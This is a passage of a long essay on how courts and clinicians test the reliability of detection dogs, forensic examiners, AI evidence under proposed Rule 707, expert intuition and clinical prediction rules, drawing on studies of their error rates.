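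Like Souter, the Supreme Court of Canada considers a sniff a search. It has done so since 2008, and it requires police to have reasonable suspicion before they use a dog, which is a lower standard than for most searches. The Canadian Press' *Some common forensics techniques aren't as reliable as courts presume* (2026) explains that when the court last considered the matter, in 2013, it justified the lower standard by finding that sniffs are accurate and minimally intrusive.

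Sara Gordon, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, disputes both findings. She told The Canadian Press that a search after an alert can be humiliating and frightening, especially for racialised people. In a paper for the *Alberta Law Review*, she writes that successful alerts "are often no better than chance", and cites the New South Wales review as showing that dogs falsely alerted 74% of the time.

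The 74% is the share of alerts after which officers found nothing, so it is not a false alert rate and cannot show how the dogs compared with chance. Gordon's other argument does not depend on this figure. Canada has no national standards for training, testing or deploying police dogs, and she found no meaningful transparency about how its dozens of dog units do this. The 2013 ruling relaxed a constitutional protection on the understanding that the dogs are accurate. If police want to keep that concession, it is reasonable to ask them to publish test results that support the dogs' accuracy.

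### When a dog's alert goes before a jury

Police who search a car on a dog's alert learn within minutes whether it contained drugs, but a jury that convicts on an alert may never learn whether the dog was right. A mistake by the jury can also put someone in prison for decades, so the threshold for acting on an alert is much higher at trial. Under the AAFS Standards Board's draft, police may use a dog's result to develop leads or establish probable cause, but even before trial it should not "be used alone as a basis for charging someone". The draft also acknowledges that its training programmes have not been validated "because there are no validated training programs".

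Fire investigators can often check whether a dog is right. They use dogs that detect petrol and other liquids that arsonists pour to spread a fire, and a laboratory then tests samples from the places where the dogs alerted. NFPA 921, the fire investigation guide of the US National Fire Protection Association, says an alert should not be considered validated unless the laboratory confirms it. Burnt carpet and plastic give off some of the same kinds of chemicals as the liquids, and dogs have alerted to them. The guide considers dogs useful for choosing samples that are more likely to test positive.

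Some handlers object that a dog's nose is more sensitive than the laboratory's instruments, so a negative result need not mean that the dog was wrong. Courts have divided over whether to admit accelerant-dog alerts without laboratory confirmation. In *State v. Buller* (1994), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the use of such evidence and left the jury to decide how much weight to give it. In *Carr v. State* (1997), the Georgia Supreme Court overturned the murder conviction of Weldon Wayne Carr, whose wife had died in a fire at their home. The jury had heard about unconfirmed alerts by a dog named Blaze, and the court held that the state had not shown the method to be scientifically reliable.

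The Georgia approach is better. The handlers may be right about some negative samples, but their argument would excuse every false alert, as the residual odour argument does for drug dogs. Jurors who accepted the handlers' argument would also be trusting the dog in exactly those cases where the only independent check had failed to support the alert.

Scent line-ups offered no such check. Keith Pikett, a sheriff's deputy in Fort Bend County, Texas, ran them for police forces around the state. He let his bloodhounds smell an item from a crime, then led them on a leash past a row of cans. One can contained the suspect's scent, and the others contained the scents of people with no connection to the case. Pikett decided when a dog had alerted.

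In 2007 Keith Pikett's dogs picked out Richard Winfrey Sr.'s scent as a match for the clothes Murray Burr was wearing when he was murdered in 2004. DNA and hair from the scene did not match Winfrey, but a jury convicted him and he received a 75-year sentence. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals acquitted him in *Winfrey v. State* (2010), holding that a scent line-up cannot support a conviction when it is the only or main evidence. In 2013 the court also acquitted his daughter Megan, whom another jury had convicted of the same murder.

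Agreement among several dogs adds evidence only if the dogs choose independently. If three dogs each choose one of six cans independently and at random, the chance that all three choose the suspect's is 1 in 216. But if the handler knows or guesses which can is the suspect's and slows down beside it, their agreement is no better evidence than one dog's choice, which may be no better than the handler's opinion. Even a correct match would show only that Winfrey's scent was on the clothes, not how or when it got there.

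Cadaver dogs, which detect the smell of human remains, raise the hardest version of the problem because prosecutors most want the dogs' evidence when nobody has found a body. Jeanette Zapata disappeared in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1976. Nearly three decades later, dogs alerted at several places connected with her husband, Eugene, but searchers found no remains. At his trial in 2007, the judge excluded the alerts, comparing the dogs' reliability to a coin flip, and the jury could not agree on a verdict. The next year Zapata pleaded guilty and described the places he had kept the body, including some where the dogs had alerted.

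The dogs seem to have been right, even in the alerts that looked like failures. The judge's decision was still defensible, because he had to rule on the evidence of reliability that the prosecution could show him, and random guesses would also have been right about some of the places.

In *People v. Lane* (2014), the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld the murder conviction of a father whose two-year-old daughter's body was never found. The jury had heard that a cadaver dog alerted in his car and at his home. The court held that such evidence is admissible if the prosecution shows that the dog and handler are properly trained and reliable, and that other evidence corroborates the alert. Standards for these dogs are still being developed. The AAFS Standards Board's draft *ASB Standard 076*, which covers certifying dogs that search for remains on land, was open for comment until November 2025.

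### A rule for machines

American judges have since begun to consider similar safeguards for AI. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's testimony in federal court must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and reliably apply reliable methods to the case. It is unclear whether the rule applies when a party offers a machine's output without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who presents facial recognition evidence but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

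The committee that Furman chairs proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if that rule would have applied to the same conclusion from a human witness. The proposal would exempt simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department opposed. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments.

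Many objections concerned the wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, "machine-generated" covers a computer printout, and a trial lawyers' association worried that the wording could make it harder to admit location data and surveillance footage that courts now accept routinely. One commenter in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) asked for standards written for machines, so that judges would not have to adapt language written for human experts. Others worried that poorer litigants could not afford the technical witnesses they would need.

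Opinions also differed on whether the problem exists. The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal dealt with speculative future needs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains that the group endorsed the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to avoid the scrutiny that human experts face.

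In May 2026 the committee produced a new draft, limited to artificial intelligence. It keeps the four requirements and adds that the other side must receive reasonable notice. A party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The new definition of AI is still wide, covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Read literally, it includes a spreadsheet that predicts house prices.

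Under the committee's note on the draft, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Whether courts admit results from large neural networks, and so from much of modern AI, would depend more on this exception than on the general rule.

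The note also lists what judges should look for, including validation in circumstances similar to the case, testing by people independent of the developer, and access to the system for the other side. Aldo would have had trouble meeting these criteria. His own handler ran his weekly tests, and the company that certified him did so when he worked with a different handler. The comparison is a little unfair to *Harris*, since Wheetley wanted only to search a truck and Rule 707 concerns what a jury may hear. But asking for independent, blinded tests at the search stage too would add little burden, and the results would apply to every later search by the dog.

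Furman's committee decided not to send the new draft for comment until it had heard from technical experts. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider, among other things, whether the rule is necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In the meantime, a party who offers an AI system's output without an expert may have to prove only that it is authentic, a much easier test than reliability.

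## Tests of expert intuition

Courts have long admitted testimony from human experts who can explain only part of how they reach a conclusion. The knowledge they can't explain is called tacit. In 1966 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to list the features they go by.

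Tacit skill can be easier to explain than it seems to the person who has it. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar wrote short instructions for telling the sex of day-old chicks, which described where to look and what shape to look for. Novices who read them sorted a set of photographs about as well as professional chick sexers did, though sorting live chicks at a hatchery's pace still takes long practice.

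Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who noticed that babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests detected them. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Interviewers took them back through particular cases and identified a range of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis of a training programme.

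Wood and Rebera argue that trained human judgement cannot be codified, because if it could, developers would probably have built it into machines already. The nurses' skill also seemed impossible to codify until somebody asked the right questions, and people can test a skill even if they can't codify it.

### Regular cues and honest feedback

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposing approaches to expert intuition. Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting crews. They usually thought of only one option, rather than the two he had expected, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead unless they saw a flaw. Over more than a decade of fighting fires, they had learned to recognise situations, including the signs that a house was about to collapse.

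As a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

The two expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted the psychologist Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory. It follows that intuition can be trusted only if the environment contains cues that are reliably connected to what happens next, and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

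House fires usually meet both conditions. Stock-picking fails the first, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting also seems to fail the first, since Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. An experienced firefighter can fail the second condition, for example in a skyscraper whose steel frame has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding.

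People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". One of his examples is an early 20th-century doctor who seemed to be good at spotting patients about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself. His record of correct predictions would have looked excellent. The drug dog handlers in New South Wales worked in a milder version of this environment because their feedback was one-sided.

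James Shanteau's 1992 review of professions fits the two conditions fairly well. He found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The first group's work generally had more predictable outcomes and better feedback. Doctors, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. An auditor may be skilled at checking unpaid invoices but poor at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals have this patchy expertise, and that neither they nor the people watching them can easily tell which tasks it covers.

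Confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an intuition reflects skill. A lucky guess and a skilled judgement can come to mind with equal ease, and people have no inner signal to distinguish them. How sure they feel depends largely on whether the information is consistent, so weak evidence that all points the same way can make them very certain. Klein agreed with Kahneman on this, although he had noticed that weather forecasters and engineers often decline questions outside their field, perhaps because they quickly face the consequences of their mistakes.

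### Judging the training instead of the answers

The two conditions concern how a judge acquired a skill. Unlike the evidence in dog tests and police logs, they can be applied without scoring any answers. That makes them useful when no record exists, as when a hospital has to decide tonight whether to act on a nurse's unease.

The two conditions are more useful for ruling out skill than for confirming it. If an environment has no reliable cues, a long career in it is not evidence of skill. If both conditions hold, people with enough talent will eventually become skilled, but this nurse may not have. The conditions don't establish how often she is right, which the threshold for acting requires. They can also give an unclear result, as with the Flemish doctors' gut feelings. Children with serious infections do show signs of them, but family doctors see so few of these children that they get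 little chance to learn the signs.

It can also be hard to know whether an environment is regular without counting how often experts are right. According to Kahneman and Klein, the result of Tetlock's study was not obvious when he began it. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by asking the experts' colleagues. This method can distinguish the best fire commander in a brigade from a mediocre one, but it can't show how often the best one is right.

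Forensic examiners are a harder case. A fingerprint examiner compares a smudged print from a crime scene with a clean one from a suspect and decides by eye whether the same finger left both. Finger ridges provide good cues, and trainees can practise on prints whose origin is known. In real cases, though, examiners seldom find out whether they were right. A conviction is not independent confirmation, because the jury may have convicted on the basis of what the examiner said, which puts the examiner in much the same position as the typhoid doctor.

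### Counting examiners' mistakes

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, and detained him. A review committee recommended testing how accurate examiners were, which nobody had done on a large scale in a century of fingerprint evidence.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of senior scientists who advised the White House, later turned that recommendation into a general rule. According to PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), only black-box studies, like the one that Karpinsky and colleagues later ran on explosive detection dogs, can validate a method that depends on an examiner's judgement. Experience, certificates and agreement among practitioners cannot replace them. The FBI's own DNA tests showed why such studies are needed. Of 80 pairs of hairs that the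 bureau's examiners had found indistinguishable under a microscope, nine came from different people.

Kaminar, writing for a prosecutors' association, reports that the Attorney General declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations, the FBI called its criteria "subjectively derived", and the federal firearms bureau complained that the council had not addressed studies it had been sent. These complaints are mostly about which studies should count, and they don't weaken the argument for counting errors.

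The Madrid case led to Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues' *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, the researchers searched a database covering 58 million people for prints that looked alike. Examiners declared a false match in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or 0.1%. They made the opposite mistake much more often, wrongly ruling out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. In effect, examiners set a high threshold for declaring a match, and Ulery and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to a professional culture in which a false match is considered the worse error.

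No two examiners made the same false match, and most of their colleagues correctly excluded five of the six pairs. A second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would therefore probably have caught the mistakes. The examiners who made the false matches rated only two of the six comparisons as difficult, so their ratings gave little warning of the errors.

Leaving out inconclusive answers, PCAST put the false match rate at 1 in 604 in the FBI study and 1 in 24 in a study at another crime laboratory. It accepted fingerprint comparison as valid but wanted juries to hear that the rate could be as high as 1 in 18. It also warned that mistakes might be more common in casework, because the participants had known they were being tested.

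The FBI's database has since grown, so a search is more likely to find the right person, but also more likely to find strangers with similar prints. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested whether this led to more false matches in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, and apparently it did not. The 156 examiners declared a false match in 0.2% of their responses to prints from different fingers, and one examiner made most of those errors. Again, no two examiners made the same false match, though other examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions.

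Even a 0.2% rate of false matches matters when true matches are rare. In *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, To and Cuellar (2026) report 2,830 responses to prints from the same finger and 11,394 to prints from different ones. Examiners declared a match in 62.6% of the first group and 0.2% of the second, so nearly 99% of the matches they declared were right. If only one comparison in a hundred had involved the right finger, about 76% of their declared matches would have been right. Examiners are closer to that situation when they check a list of similar prints from a database, which may not include the culprit's, than when they compare a print with that of a suspect the police found by other means.

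### When the right gun is always in the box

Guns leave microscopic marks on bullets and cartridge cases, and firearms examiners compare these marks to decide whether a particular gun fired them. Their professional association tells them to declare a match when the marks are in "sufficient agreement". PCAST pointed out that this is circular, because the association defines sufficient agreement by whether the examiner is convinced.

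Firearms examiners had long said that they almost never made a false match, and they had studies to support this. In a typical study, an examiner received test bullets from each of ten guns and had to say which of those guns had fired each bullet in a second set. Across four such studies, examiners made two false matches in more than 10,000 answers. But the right gun was always among the ten, so an examiner could score perfectly by choosing the closest match. The director of a military forensic laboratory compared these tests to a Sudoku puzzle because each answer also narrowed the options for the rest.

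In another study, two of the 15 samples came from a gun that was not in the set. For those two, examiners gave 188 correct eliminations, 138 inconclusive answers and four false matches. Among the definite answers, the false match rate was about 2%, roughly a hundred times the rate in the four earlier studies.

The first study to avoid these problems came from the Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre outside law enforcement. Each of 218 examiners made 15 separate comparisons, ten of them between different guns. They made 22 false matches, or 1 in 66 definite answers, and 20 of these came from just five examiners. PCAST considered the design sound but said one study was not enough to establish the method.

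The result was odd because fingerprint comparison passed with two studies, one of which had a false match rate of 1 in 24, while firearms comparison fell short with a single study that had a lower rate, 1 in 66. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (2025) treats the validity of such methods as a matter of degree, which suits this evidence better than a pass-or-fail threshold.

The FBI then ran a larger firearms study, in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*). The researchers chose difficult material, including consecutively made barrels and steel cartridge cases, which take marks poorly. The false match rate was about 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases. Four-fifths of the examiners made no errors on bullets, but one examiner declared a match in four of 18 comparisons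 between different guns. Neither years of experience nor type of training was related to errors, which supports PCAST's refusal to accept experience as evidence.

Monson and colleagues suggest that examiners might make fewer errors in casework, where the material is usually easier. But the participants were volunteers who knew they were in a study, and 83 of the 256 people who first showed interest never took part. Both facts could make the results better than those of ordinary practice.

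### What to do with "inconclusive"

Examiners in the FBI's firearms study could also answer "inconclusive", and did so about two-thirds of the time when the bullets came from different guns. The error rate depends heavily on how researchers count those answers. For bullets from different guns, examiners gave 20 false matches, 961 correct eliminations and 1,861 inconclusive answers. For bullets from the same gun, they gave 1,076 correct matches, 41 false eliminations and 288 inconclusive answers.

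| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the total, but not as errors | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 41 of 1,405 (2.9%) |
| Left out altogether | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 41 of 1,117 (3.7%) |
| Counted as errors | 1,881 of 2,842 (66%) | 329 of 1,405 (23%) |

Monson and colleagues defend the first row. Bullets are often damaged or poorly marked, and an examiner who cannot tell which gun fired one should say so. An inconclusive answer makes no claim about the gun, so in their view it can't be false. Counting such answers with the false matches would group an honest admission of doubt with a mistake that can send innocent people to prison.

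Critics reply that an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have a perfect score in the first row. Some therefore want to count an inconclusive answer as a failure of the method, though not of the individual, when the truth is known. Others would compare each answer with the consensus of a panel. But in one firearms study, all 13 examiners agreed on only seven of 20 comparisons. In a study of palm prints, examiners declared a match 45 times when the consensus was exclusion, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

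When an examiner reports a match, a jury needs to know the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often examiners declare a match for bullets from the same gun than for bullets from different guns. In this study those rates were 76.6% and 0.7%, a ratio of about 109. Calculating this ratio doesn't require deciding whether the other answers were errors, which removes much of the dispute.

The same method shows that an inconclusive answer is also evidence. Examiners gave one for 65% of bullets from different guns but only 20% of bullets from the same gun, so an inconclusive answer lowers the odds that the bullet came from the suspect's gun by a factor of about three. The profession's scale has three grades of inconclusive, and the grade closest to elimination was ten times as common when the guns were different. A defendant therefore has reason to dispute a claim that an inconclusive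 result is neutral, at least if the examiner behaves like those in the study.

That last condition is the weak point of the first row. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* notes how little anyone knows about where examiners set their threshold for a match in real cases. The threshold could shift if, for example, police have told the examiner that the suspect confessed. In the FBI study, examiners gave the grade of inconclusive closest to a match for 268 bullets from different guns. If they had called half of those a match, the false match rate would have risen from 0.7% to 5.4%, and the likelihood ratio would have fallen from 109 to about 15. Laboratories can reduce the risk by keeping such details from examiners and by slipping test cases into ordinary work where that is practical.

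### How far an examiner may go in court

Some American courts have responded by limiting what firearms examiners can say. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a trial judge in Washington, D.C., allowed an examiner to testify only that a gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland voted 4–3 to overturn a murder conviction because an examiner had told the jury, without qualification, that bullets came from the defendant's revolver. The majority, which discussed the treatment of inconclusive answers at length, held that the research could support testimony that marks on bullets were consistent with a particular gun, but not that the gun had certainly fired them.

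The courts were right to rule out claims of certainty, since even the best studies found false matches. But the wording they allow hides the difference between a match and an inconclusive result. An examiner could truthfully say in either case that the gun "cannot be excluded", yet in the FBI study a match was strong evidence that the gun was the right one, while an inconclusive result was weak evidence that it was not. PCAST's recommendation would serve jurors better. Examiners would report a match together with the error rates from properly designed studies, and would also disclose their own results on rigorous proficiency tests, which matter a great deal because a few examiners make most of the mistakes.

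## Clinical prediction rules compared with doctors and tested on new patients

Because firearms examiners differ, their average error rate gives a jury only a rough idea of how often the examiner testifying is wrong. A clinical prediction rule produces the same answer for anyone who enters the same findings, so every doctor who uses it can learn something about their own results from a test of the rule. Researchers have compared rules with doctors and checked whether a rule built in one hospital works in another.

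### A rule for injured ankles

Most people who go to hospital with a twisted ankle have not broken it, but doctors used to X-ray nearly all of them. In the early 1990s Ian Stiell and colleagues in Ottawa set out to reduce needless X-rays. Doctors recorded 32 findings for each of 750 adults with ankle injuries. The researchers dropped findings that did not help predict a fracture or that two doctors often disagreed about. They repeatedly split the patients into smaller groups, looking for the shortest set of findings that would identify every important fracture.

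*Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) lists the resulting criteria. A patient needs an X-ray if it hurts when the doctor presses on the back of the shin bone just above the ankle, on the tip of the bony knob on the inner side, or on the matching places on the outer side. She also needs one if she could not put weight on the foot just after the injury and still cannot take four steps in the emergency department.

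Suppose a 30-year-old woman stumbles off a kerb and arrives at hospital with a swollen ankle. She hobbled to a taxi and can walk across the cubicle. The soft tissue in front of her ankle hurts when the doctor presses it, but the bone does not. She meets none of the criteria, so the doctor sends her home without an X-ray.

When the Ottawa Ankle Rules clear a patient, the chance that the ankle is broken anyway depends on the base rate of fractures. Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani (2006) put that rate at about 15% in *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran*. Gomes and colleagues pooled 15 studies of 8,560 adults and found that the rules had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 25%. At these rates, 150 of 1,000 patients would have a fracture, and the rules would miss about 14 of them. The rules would correctly clear about 213 of the other 850, so about 6% of all cleared patients would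 have a fracture.

Other averages are more reassuring. Gomes and colleagues also pooled likelihood ratios from the same studies and found a ratio of 0.15 for patients who meet no criteria, which puts the woman's risk at about 1 in 40. An earlier review that they cite found a sensitivity of 99.4% in adults and a likelihood ratio of 0.02, which puts her risk at about 1 in 300. Three of the 15 studies, including one of military personnel only, seem to have lowered the average sensitivity in the newer review. Yazdani and colleagues found that the rule detected all 37 fractures among 200 patients in Iran, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 8%, by the rule of three.

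Based on the pooled figures, meeting one of the rule's criteria raises the chance of a fracture only from 15% to 18%. The rule is useful for the patients it clears, and a doctor who relies on it needs to know whether 1 in 17 or 1 in 300 of them has a fracture.

### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether experts or formulas make better predictions. He called a prediction "clinical" when a person considers the facts of a case and reaches a judgement, and "statistical" when a formula combines the facts. Only about 20 comparisons existed at the time, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). The formulas had nearly always done at least as well as the experts.

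Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that a formula can predict better than human judgment even when its weights are not carefully fitted. The paper used data on 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty had rated some time after admission. The admissions committee's original opinions had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula with carefully fitted weights for exam score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. A formula that gave the three equal weight reached 0.48.

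The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the students, so it is uncertain how much worse the committee did. Even the best formula accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in ratings. But Dawes had many other examples, which he explained by arguing that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

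Equal weights can beat fitted ones because a formula fitted to a small group also picks up that group's chance patterns. Dawes suggested that researchers need 15 or 20 cases for every fact in the formula before fitted weights do better than equal weights on new people. He also reported that a formula built to imitate an expert usually predicts better than the expert. The formula applies the expert's own policy to every case, while the expert can get distracted or tired.

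*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) gathered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Grove and Meehl, summarising the same studies, counted 64 in which the formula was clearly better, 64 in which the two were about equal and eight in which the clinician was clearly better. They found no subject or type of expert that the eight had in common, though the clinicians had often received information that the formula lacked. Other ways of analysing the studies reduced the share in which the formula was clearly better from 47% to as little as 33%.

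Doctors did better than prediction rules in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015), which covers only medical diagnosis. The review includes 31 studies and 46 comparisons, for conditions from sore throats to blood clots. In 36 of the comparisons, rules and doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses among the patients they cleared. The rule missed more in eight comparisons and fewer in two, but in those two it also raised more false alarms. No rule both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more patients than the doctors did.

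The difference is partly due to the information the experts had. Dawes claimed that nobody had shown experts beating a formula "when both are based on the same codable input variables". A doctor at the bedside can also see that the patient is grey and sweating. In most of the studies that Sanders and colleagues reviewed, doctors also filled in a form listing the findings in the rule, which may have improved their judgement by making them check each one. Sanders and colleagues also counted missed diagnoses and false alarms separately instead of combining them into a single accuracy score. Many of the apparent wins and losses were differences in caution, because using a rule designed to miss almost nothing means testing more healthy people.

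The ankle rule shows how hard it is to compare rules with doctors. In a study of 647 patients in Amsterdam, the doctors and the Ottawa rules each caught 98% of the fractures, but the doctors would have spared 62% of the patients an X-ray and the rules only 24%. On those figures doctors do better without the rules, but the doctors in the study probably knew that every patient would have an X-ray anyway. Writing "no X-ray needed" on a study form takes less courage than sending somebody home without one. Doctors' reluctance to do that led Stiell to develop a rule.

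Most of the studies had weaknesses, and Sanders and colleagues thought the most common would tend to favour the rules. Their review is therefore good evidence that Meehl's finding does not automatically apply to a doctor examining a patient. This is no reason for doctors to ignore rules, because a checklist that a new trainee can apply is useful even if it only matches a doctor's judgement.

### The professor with the broken leg

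If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a parole board deciding about a hundred of them will make the fewest mistakes by predicting that each will reoffend, unless it can tell which are the exceptions. Some psychologists thought that comparing prediction rules with doctors was a mistake. Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that such a figure does not mean a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because his future depends on his own life. That is true in a sense, but it does not help the board identify the exceptions.

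Meehl accepted that there are exceptions. He imagined a formula that predicts, with 90% confidence, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Somebody who knows the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Researchers could not have included broken legs in it, because too few professors in the data would have had one.

For a yes-or-no prediction, overruling the formula improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. If the formula is right 80% of the time, it is right four times as often as it is wrong, so a reason for overruling it must be more than four times as common among its errors as among its correct predictions. If it is right 95% of the time, the reason must be more than 19 times as common. A broken leg easily meets either threshold when the formula is predicting whether someone will go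 to the cinema, but a doctor's feeling that a patient is different probably doesn't meet either.

Meehl's example is rare, obvious and almost decisive, unlike most of the reasons people give for overruling a formula. In 1989 Dawes, Meehl and David Faust reported that clinicians who saw a formula's result and could depart from it usually did worse than the formula, apparently because they found too many exceptions.

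The medical evidence is more mixed. Sanders and colleagues found five comparisons between a rule on its own and doctors who knew the rule's result. In a study of 830 people with suspected appendicitis, relying on a score alone would have missed about 25 of the 256 who had it. Surgeons who could see the score missed none, and operated on hardly any more people without appendicitis than if they had followed the score alone. In a study of suspected blood clots in the lung, doctors who knew the score caught 89% of the clots, compared with 72% for the score alone, and raised no more false alarms.

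Dutch family doctors gained less from being free to depart from a rule. They assessed 1,002 patients with a suspected leg clot, knowing the rule's result. The rule alone would have cleared half of the patients and missed about seven clots. The doctors rated only 21% as low risk and missed about three. Their caution would have meant scanning some 290 more people to find four more clots. That could be worthwhile, since a clot can kill and an ultrasound scan is harmless, but it reflects a lower threshold for scanning rather than better judgement.

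When one error is much worse than the other, the more-than-half test no longer applies, and a doctor can reasonably overrule a reassuring score on weak evidence. Overruling an alarming score takes stronger evidence, closer to that in the broken-leg example. None of the studies compared doctors who had a rule with doctors who had none, so they do not show whether the surgeons needed the score.

### From one hospital to the next

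Hebert and Fritz (2012), in *Clinical decision rules, spinal pain classification and prediction of treatment outcome*, list the usual steps in developing a rule as derivation, validation and impact analysis. Stiell's group did the derivation step with its 750 patients. A rule nearly always looks good on the patients it was derived from, because some of the patterns in any group are coincidences and the rule can fit those too. The dogs that memorised cancer samples had the same problem.

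Researchers can hold back some patients while building a rule and then test the rule on them, which is called internal validation. But if the held-back patients come from the same hospital and year as the others, they share the same equipment, medical habits and neighbourhood. External validation tests the rule on people from other places or times. Researchers often skip this step. *Risk prediction models for venous thromboembolism in stroke* reviewed seven studies of models that predict blood clots after a stroke, and none included an external validation.

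Impact analysis, the last step, tests whether care improves when doctors use the rule. Care may not improve even when the rule is accurate. Gomes and colleagues describe an earlier review that found the Ottawa rules accurate but found no significant change in what doctors did. X-ray machines were nearby, doctors feared lawsuits, and some had not heard of the rules. Stiell's own group had more success in a trial published in 1994, when ankle X-rays fell by 28% at a hospital that introduced the rules and rose by 2% at one that did not.

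Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, found 27 randomised studies that compared care with and without a diagnostic rule. Most measured what doctors decided rather than how patients fared, and most had several possible sources of bias. Such trials are slow and expensive, so some researchers quoted in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* want developers to compare a rule with doctors' own judgement first and drop it if it adds nothing.

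Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that a rule is never fully validated, even after it passes an external validation. Patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals, and both change over time as treatments improve and laboratories replace their machines. One good result in a new hospital therefore shows only that the model worked in that hospital at that time. They want researchers to develop fewer new models, test the promising ones in many places, report how much the results vary, and keep monitoring and updating the models in use.

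This standard can be met, because Van Calster and colleagues ask for an estimate of how much a model's performance varies. If a model has done well in 20 varied hospitals, staff at a 21st can expect it to do well there too, and can estimate roughly how badly it might do. They couldn't do either if the model had succeeded in only one hospital.

### An alarm for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals began using it. The formula was a trade secret, so the hospitals depended on Epic's figures for how well the model worked.

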